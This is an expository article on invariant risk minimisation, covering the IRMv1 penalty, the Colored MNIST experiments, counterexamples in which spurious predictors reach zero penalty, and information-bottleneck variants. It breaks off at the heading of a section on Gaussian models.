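# Invariant risk minimisation and its limits when spurious features are high-dimensional

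## Learning from several environments and the invariance penalty

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a predictive model on data from several sources to rely only on patterns that hold in all of them. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) to address a common failure of machine learning, in which a model does well on data like its training data but badly once conditions change.

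The motivating example in the 2019 paper is a classifier that has to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a neural network can score well in training by classifying the landscape. It then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026), by one of the 2019 paper's four authors, retells the case with a training set that includes a minority of cows on beaches and camels on grass. The network still makes no training mistakes, because it uses the landscape for the majority and memorises the label of each exception. Memorising here means fitting a training example through noise peculiar to it, which does not help with new examples, so the network still classifies new cows on beaches as camels.

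IRM starts from an objection to the common practice of shuffling all the examples together before splitting them into training and test sets. Shuffling discards the record of what changed from one source of data to the next. The handwritten digits in the original NIST collection, for instance, came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST carefully mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would look alike. Suppose cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and in 90% of the pictures from another. That difference is evidence that grass is not part of what makes an animal a cow, and pooling the pictures removes it.

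### Environments, features and risks

An environment $e$ is one source or condition of data collection, such as a country, a hospital or a time period, with its own joint distribution $P(X^e, Y^e)$ of inputs and labels. An invariant feature, such as the shape of the animal, has the same relation to the label in every environment. Some papers call it a "core" or "stable" feature. A spurious feature, such as the landscape, has a relation to the label that changes between environments. It is also called an "environmental" or "shortcut" feature.

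A loss function $\ell$ scores each prediction, and the risk of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$ is its expected loss, $R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)]$. This is a population risk because the expectation is over the whole distribution rather than a sample. The population error is the probability of a wrong label over the whole distribution, while the training error is the share of training examples that the predictor labels wrongly. The standard way to train a model is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which picks the predictor with the lowest average loss on the pooled training data.

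ERM is a sensible rule when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. IRM has a harder target, the worst-case risk

$$R^{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}} R^e(f),$$

where "OOD" stands for "out of distribution" and $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ contains every environment that could arise, including those that contributed no training data. With wrong labels in place of loss, the same maximum gives the robust error. Nobody can compute either from the training environments $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}$ alone, so any method has to assume something about how the unseen environments resemble the seen ones. The assumption behind IRM is that whatever stayed fixed across the training environments will go on staying fixed.

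### A regression with one stable cause

Arjovsky and colleagues make the idea concrete with a regression problem in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

Each $\mathcal{N}(0,\cdot)$ is an independent draw of Gaussian noise with the given variance. The training data come from two environments, with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. The task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$ by least squares, and there are three regressions to try.

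| Regression of $Y$ on | Weights on $(X_1, X_2)$ | At $\sigma^2 = 10$ | At $\sigma^2 = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ alone | $(1,\ 0)$ | $(1,\ 0)$ | $(1,\ 0)$ |
| $X_2$ alone | $(0,\ \sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\tfrac12))$ | $(0,\ 0.952)$ | $(0,\ 0.976)$ |
| both | $(1/(\sigma^2+1),\ \sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1))$ | $(0.091,\ 0.909)$ | $(0.048,\ 0.952)$ |

Only the regression on $X_1$ has the same coefficients in both environments. $X_1$ is the cause of $Y$, and changing the noise or intervening on $X_2$ does not change the mechanism from $X_1$ to $Y$.

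ERM does not find the rule $\hat Y = X_1$. With equal amounts of data from the two environments, the pooled fit puts weight 1/16 on $X_1$ and 15/16 on $X_2$, and its mean squared error is about 0.94, compared with 15 for $\hat Y = X_1$. The spurious feature $X_2$ is a much better predictor on these data because it is a copy of $Y$ with a little noise added. But if an intervention in another environment holds $X_2$ at one million, the pooled fit is off by more than 900,000, while $\hat Y = X_1$ is as accurate as before. If interventions can push the inputs arbitrarily far while the noise in $Y$ stays within a finite range, $\hat Y = X_1$ is the only predictor with finite worst-case risk.

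Invariance by itself is not enough, though. The rule that always predicts zero is invariant too, and useless.

Some older remedies also fail on this example. Arjovsky and colleagues show that minimising the largest error over the training environments amounts to minimising a weighted average of the environments' errors, and here every such average gives $X_2$ a coefficient between 10/11 and 20/21. Methods that select features with the same distribution in every environment would reject $X_1$, because its variance doubles from the first environment to the second. Invariant causal prediction, an earlier statistical method, requires variables that leave the same distribution of prediction errors in every environment, and no variables do so here because the noise in $Y$ changes between environments.

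### The IRM problem

IRM splits the predictor into two parts. A representation $\Phi$ turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction (the word "classifier" covers the last layer in regression problems as well). The method then looks for a representation on which one and the same classifier is optimal in all the training environments at once:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{such that, for every } e, \quad R^e(w \circ \Phi) = \min_{u}\, R^e(u \circ \Phi).$$

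Here $e$ runs over the training environments, and $u$ over all the classifiers that could take the place of $w$.

In the regression above, a representation that keeps both variables fails the constraint because the best weights differ between $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$. A representation that keeps $X_1$ and deletes $X_2$ satisfies it with $w = 1$. Minimising the sum of risks excludes useless representations such as the constant zero.

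For squared error and for cross-entropy (the usual loss in classification), with no restriction on $w$, the constraint means that the average label given the features, $\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h]$, must agree across environments wherever their features overlap. Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, require the whole distribution of the label given the features to agree. In the regression example, $X_1$ meets only the first condition, because it gives the same average $Y$ in both environments but twice the scatter around it in the second environment.

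Under the stricter definition, Toyota and Fukumizu prove that an exact solution of the two-level problem minimises the worst-case risk if the training data cover every value of the invariant features, the representation has more dimensions than those features, and the label distribution meets some technical conditions. The result depends most on a further condition, that every representation that is invariant across the training environments is also invariant across all environments. Toyota and Fukumizu say that this does not hold in general, and they leave open which training environments would guarantee it in their setting. They also do not address whether a practical algorithm can solve the two-level problem.

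### From the constraint to a penalty

The two-level problem is hard because every constraint contains its own optimisation. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a single training loss, called IRMv1, in a few steps. Each step swaps the original condition for something easier to check.

They begin by turning the constraint into an invariance penalty, which is a term added to the loss to measure departure from invariance:

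$$\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda\, \mathbb{D}(w, \Phi, e).$$

Here $\mathbb{D}$ measures how far $w$ is from being optimal in environment $e$, and $\lambda \ge 0$ sets the weight of invariance relative to accuracy.

The obvious choice for $\mathbb{D}$ is the squared distance between $w$ and the best classifier for that environment. For least squares there is a formula for the best classifier,

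$$w^e_\Phi = \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)Y^e],$$

so one could compute $\|w - w^e_\Phi\|^2$ directly. This turns out badly. Take the regression example, let the representation keep $X_1$ and multiply $X_2$ by a number $c$, and fix $w = (1, 0)$, which ignores the second feature. The invariant representation is the one with $c = 0$. When $c$ is small but not zero, the best classifier undoes the shrinking by giving the second feature a huge weight, $0.909/c$ in the environment with $\sigma^2 = 10$. The distance penalty is then about 1.65 at $c = 1$ and about 8,265 at $c = 0.01$, and exactly zero at $c = 0$. So the penalty climbs as the representation approaches the right answer and drops to zero only at that single point. Gradient descent, which follows the local slope of the loss, would move away from it. The penalty also shrinks as $c$ grows, which rewards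 a larger dose of the spurious feature.

The trouble comes from the matrix inverse, so the next step removes it. A classifier is optimal for least squares exactly when it satisfies the normal equations, $\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]w = \mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]$, and one can penalise the gap between the two sides:

$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{lin}}(w,\Phi,e) = \big\| \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top]\,w - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)Y^e] \big\|^2.$$

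In the same test this penalty equals $100c^2$, which is smooth and has its minimum at $c = 0$. The penalty is zero if and only if $w$ is optimal for the environment.

An optimiser could still make the penalty vanish by rescaling alone. Multiplying the representation by a small number $\gamma$ and dividing the classifier by $\gamma$ leaves the predictions unchanged, but $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{lin}}$ shrinks towards zero with $\gamma$. Arjovsky and colleagues prevent this by fixing the classifier. In principle this loses no generality, because any invertible change to the features can be absorbed into the classifier. One can therefore choose any non-zero $w$ in advance and search only for representations on which that $w$ is optimal in every environment.

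How simple can the fixed classifier be? For linear predictors, a single number is enough. Write the whole predictor as a vector of weights $v$. Arjovsky and colleagues prove, for convex differentiable risks, that $v$ can arise from some representation with a classifier optimal in all the environments exactly when

$$v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0 \quad \text{for every } e.$$

The left-hand side is the slope of the risk as one scales the predictor up or down. If neither a slightly larger nor a slightly smaller multiple of $v$ would do better in any environment, $v$ qualifies. One can therefore let $\Phi$ be the entire predictor, put a dummy classifier $w$ on top with its value fixed at 1.0, and penalise the squared gradient of each environment's risk with respect to that scalar:

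$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2. \qquad \text{(IRMv1)}$$

The same expression makes sense for any convex loss and for a $\Phi$ that is a deep network, which is how people use it.

In the regression example, the pooled ERM fit has weights 1/16 and 15/16, and its gradient is about $+0.59$ in the environment with $\sigma^2=10$ and $-0.59$ in the other. A slightly smaller multiple of the predictor would therefore lower the risk in the first environment, and a slightly larger one would lower it in the second. The gradients cancel in the pooled data, so ERM leaves the predictor unchanged, but their squares add up to a penalty of about 0.69. With both environments, the penalty is zero at only two weight vectors, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 0)$, and the risk is lower at $(1, 0)$.

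But the penalty weight $\lambda$ has to be large. Summed over the two environments, the invariant rule's risk is 30 and the pooled fit's is less than 2, so the invariant rule has the lower total loss only when $\lambda$ is above about 41. The sample code printed with Arjovsky and colleagues' paper weights the penalty 100,000 times as heavily as the error.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" acknowledges some weaknesses in its method. The penalised loss is non-convex, so the result depends on where training starts. The guarantee that invariance carries over from the training environments to all others covers only linear representations, and the number of environments it requires grows with the dimension of the data. The paper also leaves open whether there are non-invariant predictors that neither the risk term nor the penalty would discard.

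### Colored MNIST

The experiment that made IRM known uses digits with artificial colours. Arjovsky and colleagues labelled MNIST images 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, then flipped the label at random in 25% of cases. They coloured each image red or green to match the resulting label, except in 20% of cases in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment. A rule based on perfect recognition of the digit is right 75% of the time in every environment. A rule based only on colour is right 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment.

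| Model | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible invariant rule | 75 | 75 |

ERM's objective rewards training accuracy, and the ERM network reached slightly more than the 85% that colour alone gives on average. Its test accuracy, however, was far below the 50% expected from guessing. The IRM network's accuracy was about 17 points lower than ERM's in training and about 50 points higher in the test. The greyscale model, whose images contain no colour, scored roughly six points higher than IRM in the test, which shows how much room IRM had to improve.

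A penalty on one scalar can detect colour here. Suppose a network's output, read as log-odds, is $+c$ for one colour and $-c$ for the other. The best value of $c$ is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ in the first training environment and $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$ in the second, so no single scale is optimal in both and the penalty stays positive. For a network that reads the digit, the best value is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ in both environments.

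Later tests made the result look more fragile. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets, and compared nine training methods under equal conditions, holding out each environment in turn. When they chose settings such as $\lambda$ by accuracy on spare data from the training environments, IRM averaged 51.8% on Colored MNIST and ERM 52.0%. When they chose the settings by accuracy in the test environment, which users cannot legitimately do in practice, IRM reached 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. The gap makes sense because colour helps predict the label in the spare data just as it does in the training data, so a user who tunes on the spare data will tend to turn the penalty down. Across the seven datasets, no method beat ERM's average by more than one point. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization*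 (2024) points out that DomainBed trains on batches of fewer than 512 images, while the original experiment used 25,000. A gradient penalty is harder to estimate from fewer examples. But batch size cannot be the whole explanation, since IRM did well in DomainBed when the settings were chosen by test accuracy. Looking back, Lopez-Paz writes that the evidence for IRM as a better alternative to ERM "was limited".

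Newer evidence from text is more favourable. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) used three mechanisms to build shortcuts into collections of reviews, news articles and film plots, then reversed each shortcut in the test data. One mechanism copies the Colored MNIST design, with inserted words in place of colours. IRMv1 beat ERM on the reversed data in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate on data like the training data. On book reviews with the inserted words, accuracy on the reversed data rose from 11.7% with ERM to 67.2% with IRMv1. IRMv1 also did better on a naturally occurring correlation between gender and profession in a corpus of biographies, although the researchers resampled the biographies to make the correlation's strength differ between environments.

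These effects are large, but the trained part of the model was small. Grunenwald and colleagues froze the language model and trained only a linear layer on its 768 output features, using about 70,000 to 100,000 examples. Such a layer has far too few weights to memorise the exceptions in its training data. The researchers warn that IRM may behave differently in models with much more capacity, which could satisfy the penalty without generalising as intended.

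### Exact fitting, margins and weight norms

A model is overparameterised when it has more adjustable parameters than training examples. Modern networks often are, and they can then interpolate the data, meaning they fit every training example correctly. Usually many settings of the weights interpolate the same data, so it matters which one training reaches. A training algorithm's tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others is called its implicit bias.

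The margin and the weight norm help to compare the candidates. A linear rule's margin on an example is the label, plus or minus 1, times the rule's score, so it is positive when the rule classifies the example correctly. The weight norm $\|w\|$ is the length of the weight vector. Doubling all the weights doubles every margin without changing any decision, so the normalised margin divides the margin by the weight norm and by a scale for the inputs.

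Two photographs, one of a cow and one of a camel, are described by three features: animal shape, background and brightness. The cow has label $+1$ and features $(1, 2, 1)$; the camel has label $-1$ and features $(-1, -2, 1)$. With three weights and two examples, the problem is overparameterised. The weights $(1, 0, 0)$ use shape alone and give both photographs a margin of 1, with norm 1. The weights $(0, 0.5, 0)$ use background alone and reach the same margins with norm 0.5. The minimum-norm separator, the smallest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1, is $(0.2, 0.4, 0)$, with norm about 0.45. Its direction is called the maximum-margin direction because it has the largest possible normalised margin on the worst example. All three rules interpolate the training data, but the minimum-norm rule puts twice as much weight on background as on shape, only because the background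 feature takes larger values.

Lopez-Paz describes IRM as underspecified in two ways because training supplies only some of the environments and only finitely many examples from each. When does a predictor that relies on spurious features have a small invariance penalty? Why might training lead away from the invariant rule even when that rule makes no errors, as with the shape rule for the cow and the camel?

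## What a zero penalty establishes when data are unlimited

If every environment supplied unlimited data, so that its risk could be computed exactly, a zero penalty would establish only that, in each training environment, no multiple of the predictor's output has a lower risk than the output itself. The IRM constraint is stricter, because it compares the classifier with every other function of the same features, including nonlinear ones. Neither condition shows that the predictor ignores spurious features.

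Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, prove that every predictor that satisfies the IRM constraint has a zero penalty, because the constraint already covers rescaling the output. The converse is false. Arjovsky and colleagues mention the simplest counterexample, the null predictor, which always outputs zero. If the average label is 2 in every environment, the constant prediction 2 has a lower risk than zero, but no multiple of zero equals 2. A predictor can also use only invariant features and still have a positive penalty. In the regression example, $\hat Y = 0.5X_1$ has a positive penalty because doubling it lowers the risk in both environments.

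### One equation per environment

Theorem 4 of the 2019 paper gives the zero-penalty condition for a linear predictor with weights $v$: $v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0$ in every environment. The proof shows how weak this condition is. A linear representation $\Phi$ deletes some directions of the input, so the classifier can only produce weight vectors orthogonal to them. The classifier is optimal in environment $e$ exactly when the gradient $\nabla R^e(v)$ lies in the deleted directions. Since $v$ is orthogonal to those directions, it is orthogonal to the gradient.

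Conversely, suppose $v$ is orthogonal to the gradient in every environment. Let $\Phi$ be the single feature $v^\top x$, which is the predictor's output. This representation removes everything orthogonal to $v$, including all the gradients, so a classifier that multiplies the feature by 1 is optimal in every environment. The representation in the theorem can therefore be the predictor itself, including any spurious features it uses.

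Each environment supplies one equation in the $d$ unknown weights. For squared error the solutions of each equation form an ellipsoid that passes through $v = 0$, so the null predictor always qualifies. In the regression example the equation is

$$\sigma^2 v_1^2 + 2\sigma^2 v_1v_2 + (2\sigma^2+1)v_2^2 = \sigma^2 v_1 + 2\sigma^2 v_2.$$

With the environment $\sigma^2 = 10$ alone, every point on an ellipse has zero penalty, including $(0, 0.952)$, which uses only the spurious feature. Dividing each environment's equation by its $\sigma^2$ and subtracting one from the other leaves $v_2^2 = 0$, so only $(1,0)$ and $(0,0)$ have zero penalty in both environments. Two equations were enough for two weights, but when there are many more weights than environments, a surface of solutions usually remains.

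### A false solution with two bits

Kamath and colleagues settled a question that the 2019 paper had left open. In a simplified version of Colored MNIST, they found a non-invariant predictor that neither the penalty nor the risk term rules out. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The bit $X_1$ represents the digit and differs from the label with probability $\alpha$ in every environment. The bit $X_2$ represents the colour and differs from the label with probability $\beta_e$, which changes between environments. Each environment is therefore described by a pair $(\alpha, \beta_e)$, and the loss is half the squared error.

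With the proportions of the original experiment, $(0.25, 0.1)$ and $(0.25, 0.2)$, the method works as intended. The zero-penalty condition and the full constraint both lead to $0.5X_1$, which has a loss of 0.375 in every environment with $\alpha = 0.25$. ERM's predictor has a loss of 0.985 at $(0.25, 0.9)$.

Now let the training environments be $(0.1, 0.2)$ and $(0.1, 0.25)$, so that the digit is more reliable than the colour in both. Take predictors of the form $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$ and write $a = 1-2\alpha = 0.8$ and $b_e = 1-2\beta_e$, which is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. The penalty is zero when

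$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2ab_e\,w_1w_2 = a\,w_1 + b_e\,w_2$$

in both. Subtracting one equation from the other gives $2a\,w_1w_2 = w_2$. If $w_2 = 0$, the solutions are the null predictor and $0.8X_1$. But $w_1 = 1/(2a) = 0.625$ also works, with $w_2 = \pm 0.331$.

One scale can suit both environments, even though the colour is less reliable in one of them, because a more reliable colour bit has two opposing effects. It agrees more often with the label, which favours larger outputs, but it also agrees more often with the digit bit, which already makes the outputs larger. At $w_1 = 0.625$ these effects cancel, whatever the value of $\beta_e$.

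| Predictor | Weights on $(X_1, X_2)$ | Loss at (0.1, 0.2) | Loss at (0.1, 0.25) | Loss at (0.1, 0.9), test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | (0.692, 0.246) | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Lowest risk under the IRM constraint | (0.8, 0) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Lowest risk with zero penalty | (0.625, 0.331) | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Null predictor | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

(The paper prints 0.28 for ERM in the test environment, but the outputs it lists for ERM give 0.30.)

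The zero-penalty solution with the lowest training risk relies on colour more than ERM does and has a higher test loss. The digit still determines the sign of its output, as it does for ERM's predictor and $0.8X_1$, so all three have the same 10% error in every environment. The higher test loss in this example therefore comes from misplaced confidence rather than additional wrong labels.

The false solution violates the full IRM constraint. When the digit bit is $+1$ and the colour bit is $-1$, it outputs 0.294, but the average label is 0.385 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. No single function of the output can match both averages. Multiplying the outputs by a constant cannot correct them, because they are too low when the bits disagree and slightly too high when the bits agree.

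Kamath and colleagues prove that more environments would not help, because any two distinct environments with the same $\alpha$ already give the same zero-penalty solutions as all of them together. A heavier penalty makes the predictor worse, because as $\lambda$ grows, the IRMv1 solution moves smoothly from ERM's predictor to the false one and puts more weight on colour.

The false solutions exist only when $a^2 > 1/2$, which means $\alpha$ is below about 0.146 or above 0.854. The original Colored MNIST flips 25% of its labels, so it falls outside these ranges. For the logistic loss, the usual loss for two-class problems, the same failure appears when $\alpha$ is below 0.077. In this model, false solutions can reach zero penalty more easily when there is less label noise.

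As Arjovsky and colleagues argued, the risk term discards the null predictor, which has by far the highest training loss in the table. But the risk term also selects the false solution over $0.8X_1$. It would select $0.8X_1$ if the average $\beta_e$ in training were between 0.29 and 0.71, where colour predicts the label less well and ERM gains less from using it.

Experiments with trained networks only partly confirm this. In 2021 Kamath and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits with these proportions, using 100 randomly chosen settings for each method. IRMv1 lost its advantage, but its test loss was about the same as ERM's rather than higher. When they chose a network by its training objective, both methods did about as well as the null predictor. The failure was clearer in a network with separate branches for digit and colour, which is closer to the two-bit model.

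Requiring the penalty to be exactly zero is also brittle. Kamath and colleagues took three environments with $\alpha = 0.25$, where this condition selects the right predictor, then changed $\alpha$ to 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251 and made similarly small changes to $\beta_e$. The condition then selected the null predictor. IRMv1 behaved almost as before at moderate $\lambda$, but switched abruptly to the null predictor once $\lambda$ was large enough.

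### Gaps in the full constraint

Replacing the penalty with the full IRM constraint would remove the false two-bit solution, but a predictor can satisfy that constraint and still rely on spurious features. The constraint compares average labels only where the environments' features overlap. *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that a network can learn features that reveal the environment, which leaves no overlap in which to compare labels.

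Suppose 90% of the labels are 1 in one environment and 10% in the other, and the images' colours reveal the environment. A representation that records only the environment then takes different values in the two. Predicting 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second is optimal given that representation, so the constraint holds. This rule is right 90% of the time in training, compared with 75% for a digit rule when a quarter of the labels are flipped, but it is no better than chance in a new environment with balanced labels. Guo and colleagues built a similar variant of Colored MNIST, in which colour reveals the environment only imperfectly. IRM's test accuracy dropped sharply once the spurious correlation was stronger than the digit's.

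A rule that uses only an invariant feature may still be the wrong choice. In another construction by Kamath and colleagues, each of two features has the same relation to the label in every environment, and the best predictor from either one is 0.3 times its value. The first feature's predictor has a loss of 0.47 everywhere. The second feature is zero more often in some environments than in others, so its predictor's loss varies from 0.455 to 0.5. If training covers only environments where the second predictor does better, IRM selects it, although the first has the lower worst-case loss.

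Invariance across the training environments also doesn't guarantee invariance in others. Kamath and colleagues describe a continuous path of two-bit environments on which the digit's reliability stays fixed for the first quarter and then starts to change. Even infinitely many training environments from the first quarter would not reveal that change. If the inputs and labels take finitely many values and the distributions vary analytically (roughly, any short stretch of the path determines the rest), then satisfying the full constraint on almost any two environments is enough to ensure invariance along the whole path. The corresponding proof for the scalar penalty needs infinitely many environments.

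### When invariant features determine the label

People label photographs of cows and camels by looking at the animal, so a rule based on its shape should make no errors. If a rule makes no errors in any training environment, its classifier is optimal in all of them, whatever features it uses. Every error-free rule therefore satisfies IRM's constraint. Since these rules also have the same error, IRM has exactly the same solutions as ERM.

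The argument also covers some kinds of label noise. If a fraction $q$ of the labels are flipped at random, independently of all the features, no rule can have an error below $q$, so any rule that reaches $q$ in every environment is optimal in all of them.

This reasoning counts errors, but the losses used in training give similar results. Guo and colleagues show that the IRMv1 gradient is zero for squared error and for cross-entropy when the output equals the label. With the logistic loss on a score, scaling up the scores of an error-free rule always lowers its loss, so no exact optimum exists. If the rule's margins stay above some positive number, though, its penalty tends to zero as the scores grow. Kamath and colleagues suggest requiring only that the classifier come arbitrarily close to optimal.

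Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analyse this setting in detail. They describe invariant features as fully informative if, once one knows them, the rest of the input says nothing more about the label. Otherwise the features are partially informative. Their small example has two inputs. The first, $x_{\mathrm{inv}}$, is 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel. The second, $x_{\mathrm{spu}}$, is 1 for grass and 0 for sand, and it matches the animal with a probability above one half that varies between environments. The classifier predicts "cow" when

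$$w_{\mathrm{inv}}\left(x_{\mathrm{inv}} - \tfrac12\right) + w_{\mathrm{spu}}\left(x_{\mathrm{spu}} - \tfrac12\right) \ge 0.$$

Every choice of weights with $w_{\mathrm{inv}} > |w_{\mathrm{spu}}|$ makes no errors, however often grass and cows go together, so even infinitely many environments of this kind cannot distinguish between these choices. With weights $(1, 0.5)$, a cow on sand scores $0.25$ and a camel on grass scores $-0.25$, both correct. But if a new environment has much greener grass, with $x_{\mathrm{spu}} = 3$, a camel there scores $0.75$ and is misclassified as a cow. Only $w_{\mathrm{spu}} = 0$ prevents such errors for every possible background.

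The general theorem concerns linear classification with fully informative invariant features. The label depends on which side of a hyperplane the invariant features fall, and is then flipped at random with probability $q$. The learner observes an invertible linear mixture of invariant and spurious features. Ahuja and colleagues assume that both kinds of feature are bounded in training and that the invariant features are strictly separable, meaning they stay at least some minimum distance from the hyperplane. The outcome then depends on support overlap, which holds when every feature value in a new environment also occurs in some training environment.

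- If new environments can contain new values of the invariant features, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee an error of $q$ everywhere. The gap around the hyperplane leaves room to tilt it without changing any training label, and new data can fall where the two versions disagree.
- If every combination of invariant and spurious values in new environments also occurs in training, ERM and IRM both succeed. Some of their solutions rely on spurious features and do no harm.
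- If the invariant features overlap but the spurious features take new values, ERM and IRM both fail, and only rules with no weight on spurious features succeed.

These cases do not cover new combinations of familiar values. If the training photographs showed only cows on grass and camels on sand, a rule based on background alone would make no training errors but would misclassify a cow on sand.

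### Adding an information bottleneck

Because the constraint does not distinguish between error-free rules, Ahuja and colleagues add a preference for rules that retain less of the input. This follows the information bottleneck principle, that a representation should compress the input as far as possible while keeping what matters for the label. They measure how much a representation retains by its entropy, or unpredictability. In the example, suppose the background matches the animal 90% of the time. A representation that keeps both features has an entropy of about 1.02, in natural-log units, while either feature alone has 0.69. Predicting from the background alone produces errors, so the lowest-entropy representation that allows error-free prediction is the animal alone.

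Compression without the invariance constraint can favour a spurious feature. Suppose the label depends on two invariant bits together, with some noise, and a single spurious bit predicts the label better than the pair does in training. The spurious bit is then both more accurate and more compact. The paper's combined method, IB-IRM, therefore minimises output entropy among predictors that satisfy the IRM constraint and keep the average risk below a threshold. IB-ERM does the same without the IRM constraint.

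With fully informative features, both bottleneck methods reach error $q$ in every environment, even when the spurious features take new values. The guarantee assumes that the invariant features are bounded and strictly separable, with support overlap, and that the risk threshold equals $q$. Each spurious feature in training must also be a linear function of the invariant features plus bounded, continuous noise with mean zero. A predictor that relies on such a feature adds the feature's noise to its output, which raises the entropy.

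In practice Ahuja and colleagues replace the entropy with the variance of the output, because a Gaussian has the highest entropy for a given variance. They add $\gamma\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi)$ to each environment's term in the IRMv1 loss, where $\gamma$ sets the weight of compression. Their 2021 test accuracies, in per cent, were as follows.

| Dataset | Invariant features | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM |
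|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Colored MNIST | partially informative | 16.8 | 67.0 | 50.2 | 67.7 |
| Colored MNIST with labels fixed by the digit | fully informative | 60.3 | 61.5 | 71.8 | 71.8 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife photographs) | fully informative | 49.8 | 54.6 | 56.4 | 54.1 |
| COCO (everyday objects) | fully informative | 22.7 | 18.5 | 31.7 | 25.1 |

The two versions of Colored MNIST fit the theory well. IRM's large advantage over ERM almost disappears when the digit determines the label, and adding the bottleneck then raises accuracy by about ten points. The evidence from the photographs is less clear-cut, partly because treating them as fully informative assumes that the people who labelled them ignored the background. The combined method, IB-IRM, was also less reliable than its guarantee suggests. On an artificial cow-and-camel problem, its error was 0.00 with three training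 environments and 0.43 with six, while IB-ERM's error stayed at or below 0.02.

### Where the constraint still has force

IRM helps more when invariant features only partly predict the label. A spurious feature can then lower the risk below what the invariant features achieve, but the best way to use it generally changes between environments, which the constraint can detect. Ahuja and colleagues show that in linear regression of this kind, with enough sufficiently varied environments, IRM and IB-IRM reach the lowest worst-case risk, while ERM and IB-ERM do not.

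The 2019 paper made a similar distinction in its closing dialogue between two fictional students. One says ERM is especially useful when some available predictor has zero error, because the best invariant predictor then has zero error everywhere, although finding it could take data from a great many environments. The other gives an example where invariance should matter more, in which the input is an X-ray image and the label is the result of a biopsy on the same patient. The image need not determine the label, because the label was not produced by looking at the image.

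## How many environments are needed as spurious features multiply

When invariant features only partly predict the label, IRM can exclude spurious features if the training environments are numerous and varied enough. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) derives the number needed in a simple classification model. With linear representations, IRM needs more environments than there are spurious dimensions. With nonlinear representations, that many environments are not enough, because a predictor can behave invariantly on almost all the training data and still use spurious features elsewhere.

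### A Gaussian model of classification

In the model, the label $y$ is $+1$ with probability $\eta$ and $-1$ otherwise. The label then determines the average of two groups of features:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

The $d_c$ invariant features in $z_c$ have the same mean vector $\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$ in every environment. The mean vector and variance of the $d_e$ spurious features in $z_e$ depend on the environment $e$. The learner receives a mixture $x = f(z_c, z_e)$ that loses no information, along with the environment each example came from. Each of the $E$ training environments supplies unlimited data.

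For a single feature with mean $ym$ and variance $s^2$, the log-odds of the label are a constant plus the feature's value times $2m/s^2$, which is therefore the best weight on the feature. If the labels are balanced, the error is $F(-m/s)$, where $F$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and $m/s$ is the feature's signal-to-noise ratio.

The best rule that uses only $z_c$ is called the optimal invariant predictor. Its weights are $2\mu_c/\sigma_c^2$ in every environment, so it satisfies the IRM constraint. But a combination of spurious features also satisfies the constraint if its ratio of mean to variance is the same in all the training environments. The more spurious features there are, the easier it is to construct such a combination.

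### Two environments and two spurious features

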